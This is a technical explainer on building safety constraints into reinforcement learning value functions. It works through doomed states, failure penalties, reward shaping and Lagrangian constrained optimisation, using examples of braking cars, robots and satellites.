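# Building safety constraints into learned value functions in reinforcement learning

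## How an agent's learned values can conflict with safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Engineers use the method for robots, drones, communication networks and, more recently, language models. Many of its algorithms use a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from each situation. In many systems this estimate determines what the agent does next.

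A situation can have a high expected reward even when an accident has become unavoidable, so an agent that follows its learned values may steer into the accident. Researchers disagree about whether the safety requirement belongs in the reward, the optimisation problem, a second value function, or a separate mechanism that corrects the agent after training.

### Rewards, returns and values

At each step of its interaction with the environment, the agent is in a state s, which describes everything that affects what happens next, and it chooses an action a. It then receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. A problem of this form is a Markov decision process. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may fix one action for each state or assign each action a probability.

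Since rewards arrive over many steps, the agent needs a way to add them up. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the discounted sum of all future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. Only the next reward matters when γ = 0, but when γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps later still has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

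The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect when it starts there. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect when it takes a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal in these terms: find the policy with the highest V at the starting state. For that best policy the two functions fit together as follows:

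Q(s, a) = the expected value of r + γV(s′), and V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

Q-learning, the classic algorithm, uses this relation to correct its estimates. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q estimate in the new state. A table can hold the estimates in small problems, and a neural network replaces it in large ones.

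An agent can easily get a policy from Q by choosing the action with the largest Q-value in each state. An agent that has only V also needs a model of its environment, because state values don't specify where each action leads.

Values of this kind take future reward into account. Bista gives the example of a drone that earns reward by hovering over a crowd of users while its battery runs low. Hovering brings the most immediate reward, but a good value function assigns a higher value to flying to the charging station, because a drone with a dead battery earns nothing later. These values steer an agent away from accidents only to the extent that accidents reduce reward, so a crash that leads to little loss of future reward will hardly affect them.

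### A car that has not crashed but is doomed

Most of the vocabulary of safety can be defined with one example, a car approaching a wall. The state is the car's distance d from the wall and its speed v. The only action is braking, with a deceleration of up to b = 5 metres per second squared. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same task, with brakes twice as strong.

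The failure set is the set of states the agent must never enter. Here it contains every state with d below zero, where the car has gone into the wall. (Coming to rest exactly at the wall counts as success.)

Staying out of the failure set takes room. Under full braking the speed falls steadily from v to zero in v/b seconds, so the average speed is v/2 and the car travels v²/(2b) metres before it stops. It can avoid the wall only if

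d ≥ v²/(2b).

At 10 m/s the right-hand side is 100/10, or 10 metres. A car 8 metres from the wall at the same speed has not crashed, and its position is not unsafe in itself. Yet even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall in 1.1 seconds, still moving at about 4.5 m/s. The car is in a doomed state, meaning one that has not failed but from which every course of action ends in failure.

The states that satisfy the inequality form the safe set, the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, call it the viability kernel, a term from the mathematics of controlled systems, and other writers call it the largest feasible set. States from which the agent cannot avoid failure are usually called "irrecoverable", and *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) describes their existence as a major challenge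 for safe reinforcement learning. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car and a kerb. When the car is a kilometre from the kerb, many control actions keep it safe, but when it is close, there may be none.

A designer chooses only the failure set. As *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out, the system's dynamics then determine which of the remaining states are safe and which inevitably lead to failure. If the car has the stronger brakes that Yang and colleagues assume, which slow it at 10 metres per second squared, its stopping distance at 10 m/s drops to 5 metres. The state at 8 metres is then safe, although neither the wall's position nor the definition of a crash has changed.

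A state belongs to the safe set if some policy can avoid failure from it, but the agent's own policy may still crash from there. Yang and colleagues trained a braking policy that had to avoid hitting a wall over the next ten steps. After 10 training iterations, the policy kept only a small region of states safe, and cars that started fast hit the wall. By 10,000 iterations, the region had grown close to that of an optimal controller.

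The safe set can also be described with a single function. For the car with the weaker brakes, define f(d, v) = d − v²/10. At 8 metres and 10 m/s, f equals −2; at 8 metres and 5 m/s, it equals 5.5. The safe set is exactly the set of states where f is zero or more. A set of all states whose value reaches a chosen threshold is called a level set (strictly a superlevel set, since it includes values above the threshold). This is useful for machine learning because a network that learns one number per state can represent a whole region.

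The car's function can be derived with school physics, but this is possible for few systems. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, review the long history of computing safe sets numerically on a grid of states. They report that practical uses have been limited to about six state dimensions, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robot with a camera has far more than six. This limit is the main reason for wanting to learn the safe set from experience instead.

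### Why a ban on crashing comes too late

The simplest safety rule forbids any action that leads directly to a crash. This rule fails because an agent can enter a doomed state, where it has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Massiani and colleagues describe this as a problem of feasibility, since an agent can obey the rule at every step and still reach a state where every available action violates it.

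Suppose the rule looks T seconds ahead and accepts any state from which the car can stay clear of the wall for that long. A car at speed v then passes the test until its distance shrinks to vT − ½bT². If it brakes fully from there, it hits the wall at v − bT. For the car at 10 m/s the figures are these:

| Look-ahead | Distance at which the rule first forces full braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
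| 0.1 s | 1.0 m | 9.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 4.4 m | 7.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 7.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 2 s | 10 m | 0 m/s |

A rule with a lookahead of a tenth of a second reduces the collision speed by half a metre per second. The rule matches the true boundary only when the lookahead is two seconds, the time the car needs to stop.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern by experiment. Their controller braked as gently as its constraints allowed. When the constraints covered only a few steps of 0.1 seconds, it braked too late, and some cars that had started with enough room to stop crashed. States in which a crash was already unavoidable could also satisfy these constraints. With ten steps, both errors almost disappeared.

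Looking further ahead can therefore solve the problem if the designer knows how far is enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) explicitly assumes that every state from which failure is unavoidable leads to failure within a fixed number of steps. For the car, the limit is two seconds at speeds up to 10 m/s, but six seconds at 30 m/s. Systems that take longer to fail need a longer horizon, and a value function is attractive here because it summarizes the whole future in one number that the agent can look up immediately.

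### Why the task's values can point at the wall

A value function trained only on the task accounts for long-term effects, which the short-sighted rule does not. It can still make the agent less safe, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose the car can coast or brake but not speed up. It earns one point per metre, discounted by 10% per second, and the episode ends without a penalty when it reaches the wall. The car can increase its return only by covering the distance sooner, so the best policy never brakes. At 8 metres from the wall, the value is 7.36 at 5 m/s, when the car can still stop in time, and 7.67 at 10 m/s, when it is doomed to hit the wall. At this distance, value keeps rising with speed and every speed above 8.9 m/s is doomed, so the highest values all belong to doomed states.

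The action values go wrong in the same way. When the car is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it is at the edge of its safe set, and only full braking can prevent a crash. Braking has a return of 9.33 points and coasting has a return of 9.49, so a policy that chooses the action with the highest Q-value coasts into the wall.

Massiani and colleagues give a starker example. A robot drives along a shelf and loses one point per unit of time while it stays on top, except at the far end, where the reward is zero. If it goes over the ledge, it gains one point per unit of time as it falls, until it breaks on the floor. When the shelf length, the fall time and the time scale of discounting are all 1 and the robot's speed is 0.2, their formulas give a value of about 0.63 just past the ledge. Turning back from the ledge to the far end has a value of about −0.99, so the optimal choice at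 the ledge is to go over it.

No one would choose that reward deliberately, and some sensible rewards avoid the conflict. Massiani and colleagues consider a reward that is positive only where the task has succeeded and zero everywhere else, with success inside the safe set. States from which failure is unavoidable then have zero value, while states from which the agent can finish the task have positive value. An optimal agent that can finish the task therefore avoids failure without any additional safety mechanism.

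Such bare rewards are rare in practice because they give an agent too little information to learn from. Engineers replace them with denser signals that also reward partial progress, and these tend to introduce the conflict. In another of the paper's examples, a satellite must hold a particular distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. A reward for being near the right distance, whatever the speed, also rewards a satellite that is passing through that distance too fast to avoid being lost. A reward that penalizes high speed and thrust instead lowers the values of some safe states below those of doomed ones. Both rewards describe the task reasonably, and both leave the peak of the value function in the right place. The errors lie away from the peak, where a designer is less likely to look.

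### Before training ends, or after

Designers can address the conflict during or after training. During training, they can change the reward, the optimisation problem or the set of actions the agent may use. Alternatively, they can let the agent learn the task without safety constraints and override the finished policy when it is about to take a dangerous action.

The two versions of the car may behave identically even though their learned values differ. Suppose both brake fully at the edge of the safe set and stop at the wall, one because training allowed no other action there and the other because an outside mechanism has taken over the brakes. The first car's value function assigns 9.33 to the state at the edge, which is the return the car will collect. The second car's still assigns it 9.49, the return for driving into the wall, and coasting remains its highest-valued action. If the mechanism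 fails or someone removes it, the second car crashes.

Correcting a trained agent's actions is more modular than building safety into its learned values. Massiani and colleagues note that a backup controller that makes these corrections needs no knowledge of the task, so engineers can attach it to any existing controller. The two approaches are harder to distinguish when the backup controller also operates during training, since the agent may then learn values that take the corrections into account.

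The literature contains five main approaches, four of which shape the agent in advance. The first subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent enters the failure set, and relies on ordinary training to lower the value of states from which failure is unavoidable. The second measures harm separately and maximises reward while keeping expected total harm under a limit. The third learns a second value function that measures only safety, and uses it to define a safe set within which the agent may pursue reward. The fourth ranks safety above the task, so that reward decides only between equally safe options. The fifth leaves the objective unchanged and uses a safety filter to replace any action that would take the agent out of the safe set.

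## Penalising failure within a single value function

The simplest approach keeps one reward and one value function, and subtracts a penalty p from the reward when the agent enters the failure set. Engineers often choose p by trial and error, raising it until the crashes stop. The method works with standard learning algorithms, and Massiani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough penalty leads the agent to a policy that is optimal under a total ban on failure.

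Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, add the practical argument that a separate cost signal for harm can be as hard to design as a reward, leaving the designer with two signals to get right. They prefer to keep the ordinary reward and ask how large the penalty in it has to be.

### Why reward shaping cannot make an unsafe optimum safe

Some changes to the reward have no effect on safety, however large they are. But reward shaping, which adds rewards for partial progress, can change which policy is best. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) traces this problem to 1998 work by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a simulated cyclist earned reward for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles.

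Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each reward the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for the starting term, −Φ(s₀), because the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. The shaped value of every action in state s is therefore its old value minus Φ(s). Subtracting the same amount from every action's value doesn't change their ranking, so the best policy stays the same.

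This is reassuring for the task but does not help with safety. In the previous section's example, the car is 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, where braking is worth 9.33 points and coasting into the wall 9.49. Suppose the designer gives safe states a potential of zero and doomed states a potential of −100. A car that coasts loses about 100 points as it leaves the safe set. It regains a little at each step while it is doomed, and the rest when the crash ends the episode and the potential returns to zero, so coasting is still worth 9.49, more than braking.

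Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but an agent gains the same advantage more simply if its Q-values start from the potential instead of from zero. The course notes *Reward Shaping* cite Wiewiora (2003) for this result.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: without further assumptions about the problem, any added reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy. A penalty for failure is not potential-based, because no later reward offsets it. It can therefore change the best policy, which a designer needs when the best policy for the task alone ends in a crash.

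### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues work mostly in continuous time, where a reward t seconds ahead has weight exp(−t/τ). The time constant τ plays the part of the discount factor: a large τ means a far-sighted agent. If a policy collects the return G and fails at time t, its penalised return is

G − p·exp(−t/τ),

and a policy that never fails pays nothing. The penalised value V_p of a state is the highest penalised return available from it. For comparison, let V be the highest return available to policies that never fail. When every policy that is optimal for V_p is both safe and optimal under the ban on failure, Massiani and colleagues call V_p a safe value function.

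Their condition for this is easy to state. Every state outside the safe set must be worth less than every state inside it:

highest V_p outside the safe set < lowest V inside the safe set.

(In discrete time, the comparison also includes the reward for the step that crosses the boundary.)

To see why this suffices, suppose a policy leaves the safe set at some moment. A second policy could act identically until just before that moment and then stay in the safe set. Both would have collected the same reward up to that point. From then on, the first policy can earn at most the highest value outside the safe set, while the second earns at least the lowest value inside it. The second policy therefore does better, so no optimal policy ever leaves the safe set.

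It remains to show that some finite penalty produces this gap. Suppose that failure follows within a time T from any doomed state, and that R is the highest rate at which the agent can earn reward outside the safe set. Before it fails, a doomed agent can collect at most Rτ(1 − exp(−T/τ)). It then pays the penalty, which has a weight of at least exp(−T/τ). Hence, for every state outside the safe set,

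V_p ≤ Rτ(1 − exp(−T/τ)) − p·exp(−T/τ).

The right-hand side falls without limit as p grows. The lowest value inside the safe set, V_min, doesn't depend on p, because policies that never fail never pay. The bound drops below V_min once p exceeds

p* = (Rτ − V_min)·exp(T/τ) − Rτ.

Raising the penalty above p* further lowers the values of doomed states, but it does not change the policy or return of an optimal agent that starts in the safe set, because that agent never visits those states. The gap between the values of safe and doomed states also lets a designer recover the safe set by thresholding V_p. These results require a total ban on failure, and the equivalence generally does not hold when the designer permits a small amount of risk.

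The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, exact values, and a limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take. The last assumption can fail even in a standard model of walking robots, which contains states from which a fall is unavoidable but can take infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues regard this as an artefact of the model, since numerical studies of the same and similar models found that a walker that can avoid falling can come to a stop within two steps. Smooth models of motion often have this flaw near the edge of the safe set, even when they are accurate enough for control elsewhere.

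### Why short-sighted agents need larger penalties

The shelf robot from the previous section, which pays a point per unit of time on the shelf and earns one as it falls, shows how the formula behaves. With a shelf of length L, a driving speed v and a fall time T, the threshold is

p* = τ(2 − exp(−L/(vτ)))·exp(T/τ) − τ.

Here L = 1, v = 0.2 and T = 1, so the drive back from the ledge to the far end takes five units of time. Only the agent's time constant varies:

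| Time constant τ | Weight of a penalty one time unit ahead | Required penalty p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4,405 |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 6.9 |
| 1 | 37% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 90% | 5.4 |

At τ = 0.25, the robot discounts so steeply that a penalty of 27 at the bottom of the fall counts for only half a point at the ledge. The reward for falling starts immediately, so the penalty needs a factor of exp(T/τ) to offset the discounting. A longer fall also requires a larger penalty. At τ = 1, increasing the fall time from 1 to 3 raises p* from 4.4 to 39.

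More foresight isn't always better, as the last row of the table shows. A far-sighted robot also gives full weight to the long drive back along the shelf. Without discounting, the robot would lose five points on the drive and earn one from the fall, so the penalty would have to exceed six.

Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one state from which failure is unavoidable leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) applies a similar idea with a learned predictor. At every step, it subtracts a multiple of the predicted probability of reaching an unsafe state from the reward, so the agent is penalised before it reaches one. The multiple must be large enough that the best penalised return on an unsafe trajectory is below the worst return on a safe one of the same length. This avoids the long delay before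 a penalty but makes safety depend on the predictor.

The formula for p* gives a penalty that is certain to work, but a much smaller one may be enough. In the shelf example, the formula gives the smallest penalty that works. For the car, with speeds up to 10 m/s, it gives about 22 points, but a penalty of 0.18 is enough to make full braking the best action at the edge of the safe set. Coasting there earns only 0.16 points more than braking, and the crash comes a second later, when the penalty still has 90% of its weight. The formula gives a much larger penalty because its condition compares the best doomed state with the worst safe one, however far apart they are, while the car only moves between neighbouring states. If the car can travel at up to 30 m/s, the smallest penalty that works rises to about 4.8 points.

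*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* derives a similar bound for an agent that acts in discrete steps. In this version the agent stays in the failure state forever and pays C at every step. If failure follows within H steps of entering a doomed state, every safe action has a higher Q-value than every unsafe one as long as

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H is 10 and 1.7 when H is 100. A charge of 0.11 at every step is worth about 11 points in total. A designer can estimate every quantity in this bound except H, and the paper's algorithm updates C during training from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far.

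### Rewards that keep the penalty small

The satellite example shows how much the required penalty depends on the task reward. The satellite's task is to come to rest at a distance of 10 from the planet, and it fails if that distance falls to 1 or reaches 15. Massiani and colleagues computed the values for this example by brute force on a grid of 401 by 301 states, with one-second steps and a discount factor of 0.6.

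If the only reward is one point for resting at the target, any positive penalty gives a safe value function. If the reward is one point for being within one unit of the target distance, at any speed, the penalty must be 111. With a penalty of 1, some states from which failure is unavoidable still have higher values than some safe states. The third reward, which subtracts a point at high speed and a further amount for thrust, requires a penalty of 136. Steep discounting partly explains these large penalties, since a penalty ten seconds ahead has only 0.6% of its weight.

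What matters is where the rewards fall:

- Positive rewards inside the safe set and negative rewards outside it never increase the required penalty, and may reduce it.
- Positive rewards outside the safe set can increase it, because they make doomed states more attractive.
- Negative rewards inside the safe set can increase it too, because they make safe states less attractive. They also make it harder to find a threshold that separates safe values from unsafe ones.

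It therefore makes sense to reward progress in states known to be safe, and to be wary of penalising the agent for time, speed or effort while it is behaving safely. A designer rarely knows the safe set exactly, but a rough estimate that lies inside it is enough to place some rewards well. For the satellite, a bonus for being near the target distance at low speed would be better than the same bonus at any speed.

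### What noise and approximation change

Real systems are noisy, and in many of them no policy can rule out failure completely. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of failure as low as possible. They consider tasks without discounting that end in either a goal state or an unsafe state, and derive a sufficient penalty of

(r_max − r_min)·D/C,

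or −r_min if that is larger. D is the longest time, in expected steps, that any policy takes to finish. C measures control: it is the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the probability of ending safely. (This C has nothing to do with the charge in the earlier bound.) In a deterministic task C equals 1, and it shrinks towards zero as chance takes over.

In their smallest example, an unsafe state is one step from the start, a goal is two steps away, and the agent loses one point per step. Without noise, the agent heads for the unsafe state unless the penalty for entering it is more than 2. With a 40% chance that an action goes wrong, C falls to 0.2, which alone makes the required penalty five times as large. The bound is better read as a worst case over tasks, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as exact, so that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe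 behaviour. If the goal carries a large reward, the agent may avoid the unsafe state with a much smaller penalty, or with none.

Neither D nor C is easy to measure, so their algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's own values. It tracks the highest and lowest value estimates so far and uses the difference as the penalty. In a small grid world with lava, the researchers also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Agents with small penalties walked into the lava, and large penalties slowed learning, while the learned penalty was a reasonable compromise. On a harder simulated navigation task, where any collision ended the episode, the learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but somewhat lowered the agent's return. The theory covers only unsafe states that end the task.

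The slow learning points to a limit of the theorem. Larger penalties do no harm to the optimal policy, but an agent still has to find that policy. Massiani and colleagues note that very large penalties can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned, so the smallest sufficient penalty is best in practice.

Many modern algorithms also reward the agent for acting randomly, which helps it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects penalties. The agent maximises its return plus α times the entropy of its policy, where entropy measures how random its choices are and α is called the temperature. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Every action therefore has a nonzero probability, so no finite penalty can make this policy completely safe.

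A large enough penalty still makes unsafe actions as rare as the designer wants. Suppose an agent has two actions and the unsafe one is worth 5 points less. The agent picks the unsafe action 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 27% of the time at a temperature of 5, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action in each state is safe. After training, engineers often remove the randomness and deploy the policy that always takes this action.

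Randomness during training also has a benefit. Few actions are safe near the edge of the safe set, so an agent rewarded for varying its actions stays away from the edge. The 2025 paper tested this on a simulated pendulum with a penalty of 90 for tilting beyond 90 degrees. The reward favoured a lean of 40 degrees, which the motor was too weak to hold. Agents trained at higher temperatures settled closer to upright, and their policies withstood stronger disturbances, even though training had included none. In a similar test with a one-legged hopping robot, higher temperatures again made the policy more robust but slowed the robot's gait, and some of the agents stood still.

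Neural networks cause a deeper problem. The theorem relies on a penalty lowering the values of doomed states without changing those of safe states. A network that learns a low value for one state also tends to lower its estimates for similar states, including safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in this case. The algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* also departs from its safety proof in practice. The proof uses the worst next state that a learned model allows, but the implementation averages over several models because planning for the worst case seemed to hamper exploration.

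### One critic for the goal and the obstacles

Control engineers also want a single function because separate functions for reaching a goal and avoiding obstacles can conflict. They traditionally use a Lyapunov function, which keeps falling until the system reaches its goal, to prove that it will get there, and a separate barrier function to prove that it will avoid obstacles. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, Du, Han and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated quadrotor a target behind a wall and a controller that used both functions. The drone often got stuck in front of the wall, where the pull of the target balanced the push of the obstacle. Training the two functions as separate critics (networks that estimate values) also failed to converge.

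Their alternative uses one critic for both safety and reaching the goal. It estimates future cost instead of reward, so lower values are better. The value is zero at the goal, below a level ĉ in safe states, and at or above ĉ in unsafe ones. The policy must make this value fall on average at every step. If the value starts below ĉ and keeps falling, the system can't enter an unsafe state and eventually reaches the goal.

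Du and colleagues get this shape by choosing the critic's training targets according to the region:

| Region | Cost per step | Next state in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 | The same state |
| Safe, outside the goal | Distance to the goal | The state the robot actually reached |
| Unsafe | A constant C | The same state |

An unsafe state therefore has a value of C/(1 − γ), as if the robot stayed there and incurred a cost of C at every step forever. This is the penalty method again, with costs in place of rewards. To keep the values of doomed states above ĉ, C must exceed c_max(1 − γᴺ)/γᴺ, where c_max is the highest ordinary cost and N is the length of the episode. The bound is very cautious because it uses the length of the whole episode instead of the time to failure. At γ = 0.99, C must be 1.7 times c_max for an episode of 100 steps and about 150 times c_max for an episode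 of 500 steps.

Unlike a plain penalty, the method adds a term to the critic's training objective that pushes the critic's value to fall along the robot's trajectories, and training adjusts the term's weight automatically. In simulation, the drone committed fewer violations during training than drones trained with three other safe learning methods. Du and colleagues also flew the learned controller on a real quadrotor. The critic's learned boundary moved closer to the true outline of the obstacles during training, but the critic still classed some unsafe corners as safe.

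Such errors matter more here than in an ordinary value function because the critic is supposed to serve as a proof. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) describe combined methods as the most active part of their field since 2022. They list two open problems: whether a Lyapunov function remains valid when a network only approximates it, and whether a system can meet the goal and safety conditions together when its model is uncertain.

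### Ending the episode as a penalty

Designers can also penalise failure without choosing the size of the penalty, by ending the episode when failure happens. The agent then loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. With γ = 0.99, a robot that earns one point per step for staying upright loses up to 100 points of discounted reward when it falls. This bonus implicitly rewards safety, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* removed it from three of its walking and hopping tasks to keep the task reward separate from safety.

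The size of this penalty depends entirely on the rewards still to come. The car loses no reward by hitting the wall, because it had no more distance to cover. If the remaining rewards are negative, ending the episode increases the return, so the agent has an incentive to fail as soon as possible.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found a subtler version of this problem when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach for targets under lunar gravity. They used a method called Constraints as Terminations. When the robot breaks a limit, the method cuts off its future reward with a probability δ, which grows with the size of the violation. The method multiplies the reward at each step by 1 − δ for that step and for every earlier one. δ can rise to 25% for soft limits,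 such as those on speed and joint torque, and is 100% for hard limits, such as a ban on falling over.

The trouble comes from penalties inside the ordinary reward. Robot designers usually subtract a little reward for heavy power use or jerky movements. If the task reward is r and the penalty is q, a robot that breaks a limit receives

(1 − δ)(r − q) = (1 − δ)r − (1 − δ)q.

The violation shrinks the penalty along with the reward. With δ at 25%, a power penalty of 0.8 falls to 0.6. This weakens the penalty when it is most needed, because the forceful movements that use a lot of power often break the limits on torque and speed too. With δ at 100% the penalty disappears, so a huge excess of power is penalised no more than a small one.

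Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe this as an incentive to break the limits, but it is one only when the step's value is negative. If r is 1 and q is 1.5, the step is worth −0.5 without a violation and −0.375 with one, so the robot gains by breaking the limit. If q is 0.8 instead, the step is worth 0.2 without a violation and 0.15 with one, so the penalty still discourages violations, though less than the designer intended.

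Their remedy is to make every part of the reward zero or positive. The robot earns exp(−ψ/μ) instead of losing points for using power ψ, where μ sets the scale. This reward is 1 when the robot uses no power and approaches zero as power use rises. A violation can then only reduce the total. The remedy also fits the earlier advice against negative rewards inside the safe set. However, the exponential flattens out at high power, so the robot gains little there unless it reduces its power use a lot.

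The argument for the remedy is algebraic. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained one policy with all the limits and three with some removed, but none with ordinary penalties, so the experiments don't measure how much difference the remedy makes. They show that termination itself deters violations. Without the soft limits, the robot exceeded its knee torque limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006% when all the limits were in force. The fully constrained robot broke no hard limit in 5,000 test episodes.

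The robot exceeded its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58% of the time. Episodes lasted ten seconds and targets could be up to 2.5 metres away, so a robot that always respected the limit would need the whole episode to reach the most distant ones. Breaking a soft limit reduces the expected future reward by at most a quarter at each step, and for a distant target the robot can get more reward by speeding than by arriving late.

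## Optimising under a constraint with an adaptive multiplier

With a penalty, designers choose how heavily harm counts against reward, which only indirectly determines how much harm the agent does. The lunar robot in the previous section, for example, broke its speed limit 11.58% of the time, a rate nobody had chosen. In the second approach, designers record harm in a separate signal, called the cost, and set a budget for it. Training then finds a weight on the cost that keeps the agent within that budget.

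Cost has its own value functions. V_C(s) is the total discounted cost the agent can expect from state s, and Q_C(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a. Estimating cost separately exposes dangers that a high reward can hide. At 8 metres from the wall, the car's reward value was higher for the doomed state at 10 m/s than for the safe one at 5 m/s. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the discounting is the same, the doomed state has a cost value of at least 0.89, while the safe state has a cost value of zero under any policy that brakes in time.

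### Constrained Markov decision processes

The designer's problem is to find the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward from the start, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the budget. This is a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An agent can have several costs, each with its own budget.

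Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of two routes on each trip. The fast route earns 12 points and has a cost of 40, which might be the seconds the robot spends too close to people. The slow route earns 7 points and has a cost of 20. The expected cost per trip must stay within a budget of 25. The best policy takes the fast route at random on a quarter of trips, which gives an expected cost of 25 and an expected reward of 8.25. Always taking the fast route would exceed the budget, and always taking the slow route would earn only 7 points. A constrained problem may therefore need a random policy, while an unconstrained one does not.

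Linear programming can find the best policy when the problem is small and the designer knows its dynamics. As *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes, there are far fewer results for large problems or unknown dynamics. The usual method there is to fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, which is zero or more:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

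This function is the Lagrangian. The constrained problem can be treated as a game in which an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimise L. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy meets the budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J(π). The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

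If the opponent instead chooses λ first, the best reply is the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of r − λc, where r and c are the reward and cost at each step. This works because total reward and total cost are both discounted sums. Finding that policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that the final value of L is the same whichever player chooses first, a property known as strong duality. For the delivery robot, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0.25. Both routes then score 2 points (12 − 0.25 × 40 and 7 − 0.25 × 20), and adding back λd = 6.25 gives the 8.25 points found above.

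The best multiplier also has an upper bound if some policy stays below the budget by a margin θ > 0. The bound is the reward that policy gives up compared with the best constrained policy, divided by θ. The slow route is 5 below the budget and gives up 1.25 points, so the best λ is at most 0.25. In this example, it is exactly 0.25.

### The training loop

In practice the policy and the multiplier learn together. Each iteration has four steps:

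1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Fit two critics, one that estimates future reward and one that estimates future cost.
3. Update the policy to favour actions with a high Q(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a).
4. Update the multiplier by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where J_C is the measured cost and η is a step size.

The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. The table follows the delivery robot through three updates, with η = 0.02 and λ starting at zero, so that the robot begins on the fast route:

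| Update | Measured cost | New λ | Score of fast route | Score of slow route | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 | 0 | 1 | Slow |
| 2 | 20 | 0.30 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.20 | 4 | 3 | Fast |
| 3 | 40 | 0.20 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.50 | −8 | −3 | Slow |

After the third update, the robot stays on the slow route while λ falls to 0.40, then 0.30, then 0.20. At 0.20 the robot returns to the fast route and the cycle repeats. It takes the fast route once in every four iterations, so its average cost is 25, exactly the budget, and its average reward is 8.25. However, none of the individual policies is the right one, and one in four exceeds the budget by 60%.

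Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways of counting violations, which give different results for this robot. A soft count lets episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, and it stays at zero over each cycle. A hard count adds up only the excesses, and it grows by 15 every cycle for as long as training continues.

### A level can be checked, a coefficient cannot

Setting η = 0 in the multiplier rule gives the fixed penalty of the previous section. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are the wrong default in deep learning whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. One of their three reasons is mathematical, since in some problems no fixed coefficient gives the constrained optimum. The other two concern accountability and tuning.

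An auditor can test whether a trained agent's expected cost is at most 25, and a team that raises the limit to 30 has visibly relaxed the requirement. Lowering a penalty coefficient from 0.3 to 0.2 doubles the delivery robot's cost, yet it looks like routine tuning because the coefficient doesn't specify an acceptable cost. Ramirez and colleagues grant that anyone can measure the harm a penalised agent does, but say that there is then no stated level to compare it with. However, a team could publish a level and test a penalised agent against it, so the argument supports stating a level more strongly than it supports any particular way of training.

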